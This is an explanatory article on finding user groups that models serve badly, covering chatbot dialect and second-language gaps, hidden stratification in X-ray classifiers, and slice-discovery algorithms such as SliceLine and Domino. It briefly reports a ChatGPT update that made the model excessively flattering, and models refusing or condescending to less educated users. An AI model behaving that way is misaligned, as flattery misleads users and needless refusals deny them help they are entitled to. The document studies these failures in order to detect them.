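# Finding which users a general-purpose model fails before it is deployed

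## What it means for a model to fail a group of users

Developers usually test a machine-learning model before release by running it on many examples and counting how often it gets them right. The result is an average, which can look good even when the model works badly for some of its users. Research on this problem began with models that do one job, such as reading X-rays or recognising faces. It now extends to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which developers build without fixing the tasks or users in advance.

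Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users get a bad answer 30% of the time, and the other 98% get one 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%, which looks healthy because the small group's extra failures add only half a percentage point. Lowering the failure rate for everyone else by about half a point would improve the average just as much as lowering the small group's rate to 5%, so a team trying to improve the average has no particular reason to look for that group.

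Failures in smaller groups barely change the average. OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that involve psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company's estimate that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people. If the chatbot failed every one of them every time, an overall failure rate of 5% would rise to 5.07%.

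Measured gaps can also be large. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent, which is a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) that can look things up and make changes in a shop's database. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It was 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over, though that group had only 22 people. The dialect gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. They also compared young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria with young Americans and found no significant differences between countries. A developer who checked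 only nationality, which would have been a natural choice, would have missed the dialect gap.

### Groups and slices

A group is a set of people who share a trait or a circumstance, such as writing in a second language. A slice is a set of test examples that share a property someone can describe. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of photographs of stop signs in snow, on which a self-driving car's vision system might do badly. A model can fail on a slice without failing the corresponding group, and the reverse is also possible. The two are easy to confuse because a failing slice often sounds like a failing group.

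A model can do badly on a slice of its inputs without failing a particular group of users, as with questions about long tables. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, tested how well language models answer questions about tables of data. GPT-4o was right 45.4% of the time over the whole test, but only 28.9% of the time on single tables of 100 rows or more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better overall, at 52.1%, but fell below 15% on the long tables, so anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would have picked the worse one for long tables. This weakness is worth fixing, but it doesn't define a group of users whom the model serves badly, because an accountant and a biology student may each paste in a long table one day and a short one the next.

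Second-language writers are the reverse case, a group that a model fails across many slices. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite the questions of six standard tests in the English of beginners with eight different first languages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the first language. Across the four models in the study, accuracy fell by roughly 19 to 22 points on school mathematics and by 10 to 12 on common-sense questions. GPT-5.2 also became worse at following instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, barely did. An engineer who sorted these errors by subject would see extra mistakes in mathematics and general knowledge, but nothing to connect them to the same people.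 The drops should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers chose beginner-level English to make the effect as visible as possible.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate requests that real people had typed in Chinese into English at controlled levels of fluency. Then 34 models with publicly available weights answered a sample of 5,000. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. That difference is small, but a tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.21 points, and the losses add up for someone who writes weakly in several respects. Another language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human graders. Clear content and correct spelling and punctuation mattered more than vocabulary or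 grammar. Second-language writers are therefore a varied group, and two people with the same first language may get noticeably different service.

### What counts as a failure

An image classifier fails when it picks the wrong label, but a chatbot can fail in more ways. The most obvious is giving a false answer. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that New York City's official chatbot told business owners they could take a cut of their employees' tips, which is illegal, and that the chatbots of two tax-filing companies got simple questions about filing status wrong. A chatbot can also give a true answer that is useless to the user. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations, along with the users' own notes on how they had turned out, and counted 45 failures. The most common kind, found in 15 conversations, was answering a different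 question from the one the user meant.

Refusing a harmless request is a failure, and a worse one when the model would have helped somebody else with it. A chatbot can also fail users through its manner, by giving correct information condescendingly or qualifying it so heavily that the reader does not act on it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found wrong answers, refusals and condescension together in models of that year, mostly affecting less educated users and weaker writers of English. Manner can differ even where refusals do not, so a test that counts only refusals can miss the difference. When *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for career advice under eight identities, neither GPT-4 nor Meta's Llama 3.1 refused anyone, but GPT-4 used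 more words like "might" and "could" with younger men. The study counted words and did not follow what users did next, so it is unclear whether the extra hedging left anybody worse off.

Harmful advice is hard to score because the harm depends on who follows it. A recommendation to fast for a day is harmless to most adults but dangerous to some people with diabetes. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from three leading models. Another language model rated the safety of the answers from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a user profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. The study did not check these ratings against human experts on a large scale, so the direction of the change is more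 reliable than its size.

In that experiment, every user's question had the same wording, so neither the question nor the answer showed who was at risk. This matters for anyone hoping to find failing groups in test data. In a follow-up, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question, including those users had said they would be most likely to mention, and the gap in safety did not close.

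*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines quality-of-service harms as disparities in how useful a model is to users from different sociodemographic groups. It attributes many of these harms to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

These harms fall on the user. A model can also harm people who never use it, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer ranks with its help. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to the people being assessed "third-person". Most earlier research concerned third-person fairness in lending, hiring and criminal sentencing. First-person fairness matters more with chatbots, since people probably use them more to write their own CVs than to screen other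 people's. Some failures involve both kinds. When New York's chatbot gave a business owner wrong advice about tips, the waiter also stood to lose money.

### From one task to any task

For a classifier, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, checking whether the model fails a suspected group is simple in principle. Johnson and colleagues take the model's accuracy on all the test examples of a given class and subtract its accuracy on the examples that fit the group's description. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points, the suspicion is correct. This calculation requires a correct label for every example, test data that resemble the people or things the model will be used on, and a way to tell which examples fit the description. A hospital with an X-ray classifier can often supply the first two, but the third can be difficult even for classifiers.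 For example, one model recognised collapsed lungs well mainly in patients whom doctors had already treated with a chest drain, and checking for that failure requires knowing which patients had a drain.

A general-purpose model is used for tasks that have no correct label, such as writing a short story or a letter of complaint. Eloundou and colleagues point out that standard measures such as statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives a given decision, only make sense where there is a decision to compare. A court that uses a model to predict reoffending can check it against the people in its own district, but Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a model trained on a vast body of text has no identifiable target population. The traits worth checking also change with the task, since a lender may need to ignore a person's sex and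 a doctor may need to know it.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of tasks and user traits. Eloundou and colleagues sorted ChatGPT conversations into 66 common tasks and compared names associated with two genders and four races, which gives 528 combinations of task and group. Those tasks covered only about a third of what people asked. Replacing the eight groups with every combination of ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether someone is over 65 or writes in a second language, would raise the count above 67,000.

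Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is fair across all its contexts, though they acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof. Looking for the groups that a model serves worst is a more modest aim, and finding some of them is useful even if the developer misses others. Anthis and colleagues also recommend tests tied to particular uses, with AI tools to help cover more uses.

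### Three ways a failing group comes to light

Testers can list groups in advance and check how the model performs for each one. Seshadri and colleagues found the dialect gap this way, by recruiting speakers of both dialects because earlier research had given them reason to. The European Union's AI Act makes such a list a legal duty for some uses of AI. The weakness of this method is that it covers only the groups somebody thought to list.

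A search of test data can find the group. In slice discovery methods, software gathers similar examples on which the model does badly into a "slice", and a person then tries to say what they have in common. As Johnson and colleagues note, nobody has to anticipate the failure. But someone still has to work out which people, if any, the slice corresponds to.

Failures that testing misses appear after release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says that the company's tests before launch "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That fault was in the model's general behaviour, and such checks would miss a problem confined to 2% of users even more easily.

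Some failures stay hidden even after release. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of it. This is partly because many conversations were short, and someone who asks one question and leaves has no occasion to complain. Among longer exchanges, the share was 50%. When newer models answered a sample of the same questions, they failed in under 10% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the originals, but most of their failures were still silent. Open complaints were most strongly associated with software development, where users tend to be experts and can check the result. People who cannot tell that an answer is wrong will not report it, and they may well be the people the model serves worst.

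Waiting for release thus means that each failure affects real users before anyone discovers it, and that some groups may never be noticed. Listing and searching avoid these problems if they find the right groups. How far can they replace discovery after release when neither the model's tasks nor its users are known in advance?

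## Unlabelled subgroups hidden by a good average

Even an X-ray classifier, which has one task and whose answers a doctor can check, can fail a group of patients without anyone noticing, often because its labels are too coarse. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the middle of the lung and near its edge, and a model may detect some of these much better than others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a labelled class contains unlabelled subclasses on which the model performs differently.

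Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but it doesn't reveal a failing subclass, because the held-out examples usually come from the same source and carry the same coarse labels. If four-fifths of the training cases of a disease are easy, about four-fifths of the test cases will be too, and the score will mostly reflect the easy ones. Developers cannot score the hard cases separately if no label marks them. Serious diseases also tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the subclass hidden by the average may be the one where mistakes do the most harm.

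### The chest-drain case

A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall. Doctors often treat this by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The X-rays had labels for 14 diseases but none for drains. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then marked which collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, and scored the model separately on those with and without them.

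The measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The untreated patients were the ones in danger, because an undetected collapsed lung can kill. Here the failing slice (X-rays without a drain) corresponds closely to a failing group (patients still waiting for treatment).

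Other researchers have found the same pattern, though its size varies. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a model with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) tested CheXNet, a well-known model trained on the CXR14 films, on patients in Munich. In one set of films, 73% of those with a collapsed lung also showed a tube, compared with 13% of the others, which explains why a model would learn to look for tubes. When the researchers compared collapsed lungs without a tube against healthy lungs with one, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59, roughly what guessing would give.

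That comparison is deliberately harsh, because the cue points the model to the wrong answer. A fairer test used 563 films from the emergency unit, none of which showed tubes. CheXNet's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.72, compared with 0.96 for trainee radiologists and 0.84 for trainee doctors from other specialties. CheXNet's published AUC was 0.89, so a hospital relying on that figure would have expected a much better tool than it got.

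The gap looks smaller in a newer model, MedCLIP, which learned from medical reports as well as images. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on its image features and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But software had produced the drain labels for the healthy lungs, and three of the five films they inspected were labelled "no drain" despite showing one. Such errors can make a real gap look smaller.

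### Labelling a fuller list beforehand

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden subclasses. In one, schema completion, experts write a more detailed list of subclasses, label the test examples accordingly and score the model on each subclass. The researchers did this for a hip fracture detection model with an excellent AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detected, was 0.981 overall but only 0.900 on subtle fractures and 0.911 on a rarer type, fractures of the neck of the thigh bone.

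This result is based on small numbers. The test set had 643 fractures, of which 38 were subtle, so the model missed about 12 fractures, about 4 of them subtle. In the longer 2020 version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues add that the differences in sensitivity were statistically significant at the model's chosen threshold, but the differences in AUC were not.

A list can also improve the model if developers use it in training. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings on chest films, including drains. It detected ordinary collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.981 and did no worse on patients without a drain. Of the four subgroups tested, its performance dropped most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup its makers had not labelled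 in training. This fits the idea that labels help, although collapsed lungs are also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The company ran the test itself, on films from the same sources as its training data.

Schema completion misses anything left out of the schema, just as the lists of affected groups that some laws require miss any group they leave out. Labelling every combination of disease type, age, scanner and treatment is slow and often impossible, and new treatments can make a list out of date. Doctors still encounter failures that a good average hides. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026) notes that in cancer pathology these failures often emerge only when someone breaks the results down by tumour grade, scanner or similar factors.

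### Reviewing errors and clustering examples

An expert can instead look for patterns in a model's mistakes, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call error auditing. This is how they found the drain problem. It takes less work than labelling everything, but the reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise the pattern, as a radiologist would with drains. Rare subclasses are easy to miss because they produce few errors. Only about four of the hip-fracture model's dozen misses were subtle fractures, so a reviewer would have had few examples from which to spot a trend.

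Clustering automates part of this work. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. For each class, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the k-means algorithm to sort the test images' embeddings into two, three, four and then five clusters. Each time, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most, considering only clusters of more than 100 images. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart, so that a person could examine what distinguished the two clusters.

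This worked well for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, a difference a radiologist would almost certainly notice. The method failed on MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The model did much worse on worn joints (AUC 0.76) than on metal implants (0.98), but nobody would have guessed this from looking at the clusters, because both contained similar proportions of each. Worn joints made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, and implants made up 29% and 26%.

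Clustering can find a subclass only if its embeddings differ from the rest. In the 2020 version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call their method a first attempt and acknowledge that automatic methods might never help much, which would leave developers relying on slow human review. Later algorithms use the same idea with better embeddings.

### Four causes, and whether they apply to chatbot users

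Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons why a model does badly on a subclass: it is rare, its labels are poor, its distinguishing features are subtle, or the model relies on a cue that the subclass lacks. They tested the effect of rarity using CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday photographs in 20 classes, each with five known subclasses. When they removed 75% of the dolphin images from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

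Of the causes of poor subgroup performance, rarity applies most directly to chatbots, because their training text is skewed towards native English speakers. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies hidden stratification to language models and observes that public leaderboards rarely report results for subgroups. But the smallest groups are not always the worst served. In MURA, the model did worst on worn joints, the most common of the three abnormalities that the researchers examined (43% of cases), and best on metal implants, the rarest (11%). A developer who looked only at the smallest groups of users could therefore miss a larger one that fares worse.

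Poor labels help explain why the model did badly on worn joints. Only 60% of these joints were originally labelled abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. Most chatbot tasks have no such labels, but developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers. Users who cannot tell that an answer is wrong may rate it highly, which would be a similar error concentrated in the groups that most need better answers. This is plausible, but the imaging studies offer no direct evidence for it.

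Subtle features are a bigger problem in conversation than in X-rays, because a user's question may give no sign of their age or diabetes, whereas a faint fracture still appears on the image. The imaging researchers acknowledge, though, that some medically important differences do not show up on X-rays at all.

A drain is a spurious correlate, a feature that tends to accompany the right answer without being a reason for it. Such a feature can also create an apparent performance gap between groups of people. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, studied a model that detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than the other. When they made the share of patients with drains equal for men and women in the test set, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A developer checking for differences by sex would have found the gap but might have tried to fix the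 wrong problem.

For chatbots, the cue could be a way of writing. A model may answer a question well when it is asked in the usual wording but poorly when it is asked in another dialect. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) defines differences between groups by comparing the answers each group gets when it phrases the same task in its own style. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) separates the effect of dialect from that of a user's stated identity. Of the four causes, rarity and spurious correlates therefore apply most readily to chatbot users, and both can leave traces in the text that a search can find.

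### Training against the worst cluster

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) presents GEORGE, a method that uses clusters to improve a model on hidden subclasses without subclass labels. It starts by training a classifier in the ordinary way and clustering the embeddings within each class. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, so GEORGE divides the data more finely than usual and then discards clusters that look spurious.

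GEORGE then trains a new classifier to minimise the highest average loss (a measure of error) among the clusters. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a cluster with 2% of the examples has 2% of the weight. In GEORGE, that cluster has all the weight for as long as its average loss is the highest.

In one test, models had to sort photographs of celebrities into "blond" and "not blond". Only 6% of the blond people were men. An ordinary model was 95.7% accurate overall but only 40.3% accurate on blond men. Its accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, so a developer with no labels for sex would have detected a problem but underestimated it. GEORGE raised accuracy on blond men to 53.7%, still far below the 89.3% that the same kind of training achieved with the true subclass labels. With embeddings from a separate model trained on a very large set of images, GEORGE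 reached 87.3%, but those embeddings did not help on the other three datasets.

The cluster that best matched blond men contained most of them, but as few as 14% of its images showed blond men. That was good enough to improve the training, but a person looking through the cluster would mostly have seen other people and might never have realized that the model was failing blond men.

On photographs of skin lesions, by contrast, GEORGE did not improve accuracy, but in 70% of runs it found a cluster consisting mainly of harmless lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 when the harmless lesions were limited to this kind. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that better training can help when a model does badly on a subclass because it is rare, but not when the subclass is inherently hard to tell apart from another class.

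They also give a reason to expect that clustering will find large failures. If two subclasses of the same class have identical embeddings, the classifier must treat them identically and, because they share a correct label, be wrong equally often on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that their embeddings differ at least somewhat.

This reasoning fails for a chatbot when the right answer depends on who is asking. The identically worded questions in Kempermann and colleagues' experiment would have identical embeddings, so clustering them could not separate the users at risk from the rest.

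### Missing records and unexplained clusters

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to mark out the relevant subsets in advance, but this requires records on patients and equipment that hospitals often lack. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that estimates the missing information from the image. The developer names the traits to check, such as age band, sex or image quality, and a model predicts each one. CAPRA then uses a small set of images with complete records to correct the confidence of these predictions. It gives the most weight to traits that it can predict reliably and that are associated with large differences in error.

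Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on images of eyes, skin and chests. Accuracy on the worst slice rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. The exception was on chest films, where the best method fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. On the eye images, most of the benefit came with records for only 2% to 5% of the data. CAPRA thus greatly reduces the number of records needed to use a list, but it does not add anything to the list. Estimates of a patient's age or sex from an image can also be wrong.

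Clustering can group cases by more than their recorded traits. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across slices defined by recorded traits, and from 61% to 92% across 15 clusters. The range across clusters was wider partly because the method used the model's own predictions to form them. The worst cluster consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the model had classified as positive, so it grouped false alarms together without identifying any particular kind of patient.

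Other clusters looked more like groups of people. In one where heavier men were over-represented, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts (plus or minus 10 percentage points), compared with 47% across the whole test set. Two further clusters had similar profiles, both with many tubes and other devices, but the model's sensitivity differed between them by 24 percentage points, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

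## How clustering a model's errors finds failing groups

A cluster of errors helps a developer only if someone can tell what its examples have in common. Slice discovery methods therefore look for sets of examples that a model gets wrong unusually often and that a person can describe.

### The problem in formal terms

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem for classifiers. The inputs are a trained model and a set of examples with their correct labels. The output is a set of slicing functions, each of which takes an example and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. For the chest-drain failure, a good slicing function would return 1 for every X-ray labelled "collapsed lung" that shows no drain.

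A slice has to meet two conditions. One is underperformance by some margin ε, which the user chooses:

accuracy on the slice < accuracy on the remaining examples − ε

Eyuboglu and colleagues used a margin of 10 percentage points when they trained models to test their method. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the slice with the whole dataset, which makes the gap noticeably smaller when the slice is large. If a model is 70% accurate on half the examples and 90% accurate on the other half, the worse half is 20 points below the rest but only 10 points below the overall accuracy of 80%.

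The other condition is coherence, meaning that the examples in the slice share something a person would recognise. Without it the problem is trivial. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) points out that a random handful of misclassified images has a very high error rate but may fit no single description. Unlike accuracy, coherence has no formula, so each method needs a substitute that a computer can measure. Much of the difference between the methods is in which substitute they use.

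### Searching a table of named attributes

Coherence is easy to guarantee when the data come as a table, because each slice is a combination of column values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", that also describes the group. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool that searches these combinations. One test model used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, but 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

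Slice Finder measures how badly the model does on a slice by its effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss on the slice − loss on the rest) ÷ √(variance in the slice + variance in the rest)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. People in professional jobs had a higher average loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28), because the comparison groups differ. Men are compared with women, on whom the model did unusually well, while professionals are compared with everybody else, whose average loss was about 0.33.

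Slice Finder first tests slices defined by a single condition. A slice qualifies if its effect size exceeds a threshold and the difference is statistically significant after a correction for the number of slices tested. Slice Finder then adds a second condition to the slices that did not qualify, then a third, and stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for. It does not add conditions to qualifying slices, because the narrower slices would be smaller and harder to interpret. For example, once "doctorate" has qualified, it does not test "doctorate and female".

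This keeps the results short, but Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that it can hide the slices with the largest errors. In the customer-service experiment, for example, a search that stopped at dialect would have missed that the agent did even worse with older speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Checking every slice instead takes a lot of computation, because the number of slices grows exponentially with the number of columns. A table with ten columns and five possible values in each has 50 slices with one condition, 1,125 with two and 15,000 with three. Each column can either take one of its five values or be left out, so there are 6¹⁰ − 1 slices in total, or about 60 million, and real tables often have more columns.

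SliceLine, Sagadeeva and Boehm's method, gets through these numbers by ruling out most slices without examining them. It gives each slice a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (slice error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all examples ÷ examples in the slice − 1)

Adding a condition can only remove examples from a slice, so neither its size nor its total error can grow. SliceLine uses this to calculate the highest score that any narrower version of the slice could reach. If that score is too low to make the list of worst slices, it drops the slice and every narrower version of it. The search is exact, meaning it misses no qualifying slice that scores higher than those it lists. On 192 million advertising records, only 209 of about 75.6 million single-condition slices were large enough to keep, and a search of up to six conditions took less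 than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. On tables with many correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm still had to stop at three or four conditions.

The weight α determines whether a small group appears. In the earlier example, a chatbot fails 30% of the time for 2% of its users and 5.5% of the time overall. With α at 0.95, the value used in most of the SliceLine experiments, that group scores 1.8 and could make the list. With α at 0.5, it scores about −22. SliceLine discards every slice that scores zero or less, so this group can appear only if α exceeds about 0.92.

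*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of pruning to AUC, which suits models whose users choose their own cut-off between "healthy" and "ill". It can also reduce the scores of slices with a lopsided mix of the two classes, since AUC can be misleading for those slices.

When the columns describe people, the slices these programs find are usually groups of people. Chung and colleagues note that an analyst can find unfair treatment this way without first specifying which attributes are sensitive. But someone must have recorded those attributes, and a chatbot's logs may have no column for dialect or first language.

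### Clustering images and text with Domino

Photographs and conversations have no columns to combine, so most methods for such data turn each example into an embedding and reduce the embedding's dimensions. They then cluster the examples in a way that takes the model's errors into account, rank the clusters and describe the worst ones. The clustering has to include the errors because similarity alone predicts them poorly. When Chung and colleagues ran ordinary k-means on their tables, the average effect size of the clusters was around zero.

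Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, Domino, covers all of these steps. For everyday photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text. CLIP gives an image and a sentence describing it similar embeddings. Captions describe what people notice, so images that differ in some describable way should get different embeddings. CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so the researchers trained similar models on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports.

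Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples vary most. This makes clustering much faster, but it could remove a feature that distinguishes only a few examples, because such a feature adds little to the overall variation.

The clustering step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each example came from one of several slices (25 in the experiments). Each slice has a share of the data, a centre and spread for its embeddings, a distribution of correct labels and a distribution of the classifier's predictions. Domino adjusts all of these to maximise the following quantity, where z is an example's embedding, y its correct label and ŷ the classifier's prediction:

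Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | slice j) × P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ

The outer sum runs over the examples and the inner sum over the slices. The standard way to maximise the objective is to alternate between calculating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and using those likelihoods to estimate each slice's parameters.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. For example, the embedding of a misclassified photograph might fit slice A 1,000 times better than slice B, while the classifier's wrong prediction has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. If the slices are otherwise equal and γ is 1, the photograph goes to A because the prediction is only 9 times more likely in B. If γ is 10, that factor becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the photograph goes to B. If γ is 0, errors have no effect. Eyuboglu and colleagues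 set γ to 10 and advise users to lower it when slices look incoherent and raise it when the model does not perform poorly on them.

The Domino paper also reports a simpler method, which adds each example's loss to its embedding before clustering. This often failed, probably because one number has little effect among hundreds. Domino uses labels and predictions instead, which also helps it separate different kinds of error. A missed disease and a false alarm can have the same loss, but their labels and predictions differ, so Domino tends to put them in different slices.

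A mixture model finds slices where the classifier does well as readily as slices where it does badly, so Domino keeps the ones where the distribution of predictions differs most from the distribution of correct labels. If 90% of the X-rays in a slice show a collapsed lung and the classifier reports one in only 20%, the slice ranks high. But a slice with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, all misclassified, would rank last because the two distributions would be identical. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting each slice from one kind of outcome, such as missed diseases.

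To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its images and subtracts the average for the most common class in the slice. If the slice is blond men and the model classifies hair colour, the subtraction should remove most of what "blond" contributes and leave what is particular to the slice. Domino compares the result with the embeddings of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrases. For the celebrity photographs, the researchers wrote thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman", had a language model fill in the blanks, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For X-rays, they took about 160,000 phrases from doctors' reports.

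Domino can only describe a slice with a phrase from this collection, so its last step still depends on a list made in advance, although a very long one. The phrase may also be wrong. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) gave Domino's description step misclassified photographs of women, and the keywords it returned included "man". CLIP chooses the phrase, and it has no connection with the classifier that made the mistakes.

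### PlaneSpot and Spotlight

Plumb and colleagues' PlaneSpot examines one class at a time, using embeddings from the classifier under test. It compresses each image's embedding to two numbers, then adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w. With only two other numbers, they are much less likely to outweigh the third. Confidence is also more informative than a right-or-wrong label because it distinguishes narrow mistakes from complete ones.

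A Gaussian mixture then groups the points, using a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by multiplying the error rate by the number of errors. A cluster of 20 images with 10 errors scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, and a cluster of 200 with 40 errors scores 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the larger cluster comes first even though the model does better on it. A developer who cares about small groups would want to read further down the list. It also helps that a person can look at the flat map directly, because Plumb and colleagues found that some known failures formed small or oddly shaped patches that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

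*The Spotlight* (2021) describes a method that weights examples instead of dividing them into groups. Examples at the centre of a region of the embedding space count most, and others count less the further away they are. The program adjusts the region's centre and size to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The region could shrink to a few of the worst examples, so the user sets a minimum size. Eyuboglu and colleagues report a recommended minimum of 2% of the data. Because the program measures errors only by their loss, the same region can include both missed diseases and false alarms.

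### A worked example with ten messages

Suppose a developer tests a classifier that picks out complaints from a company's incoming messages, using ten messages that are all complaints. A one-number embedding places them at positions 1 to 10 on a line, from the most standard English to the least. The classifier misses messages 2, 8, 9 and 10. Second-language writers sent messages 8, 9 and 10, and the error on message 2 is unrelated.

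These messages can be clustered by hand using a simplified version of PlaneSpot. It gives each message a second number, which is 0 if the classifier was right and w if it was wrong. Like k-means, it then looks for the two clusters with the smallest total squared distance between the messages and their cluster centres.

When w is 0, only position matters. Messages 1 to 5 are centred at 3, so their squared distances add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. Messages 6 to 10 also give 10, for a total of 20. Separating out the second-language writers gives 28 for messages 1 to 7 and 2 for messages 8 to 10, a worse total of 30.

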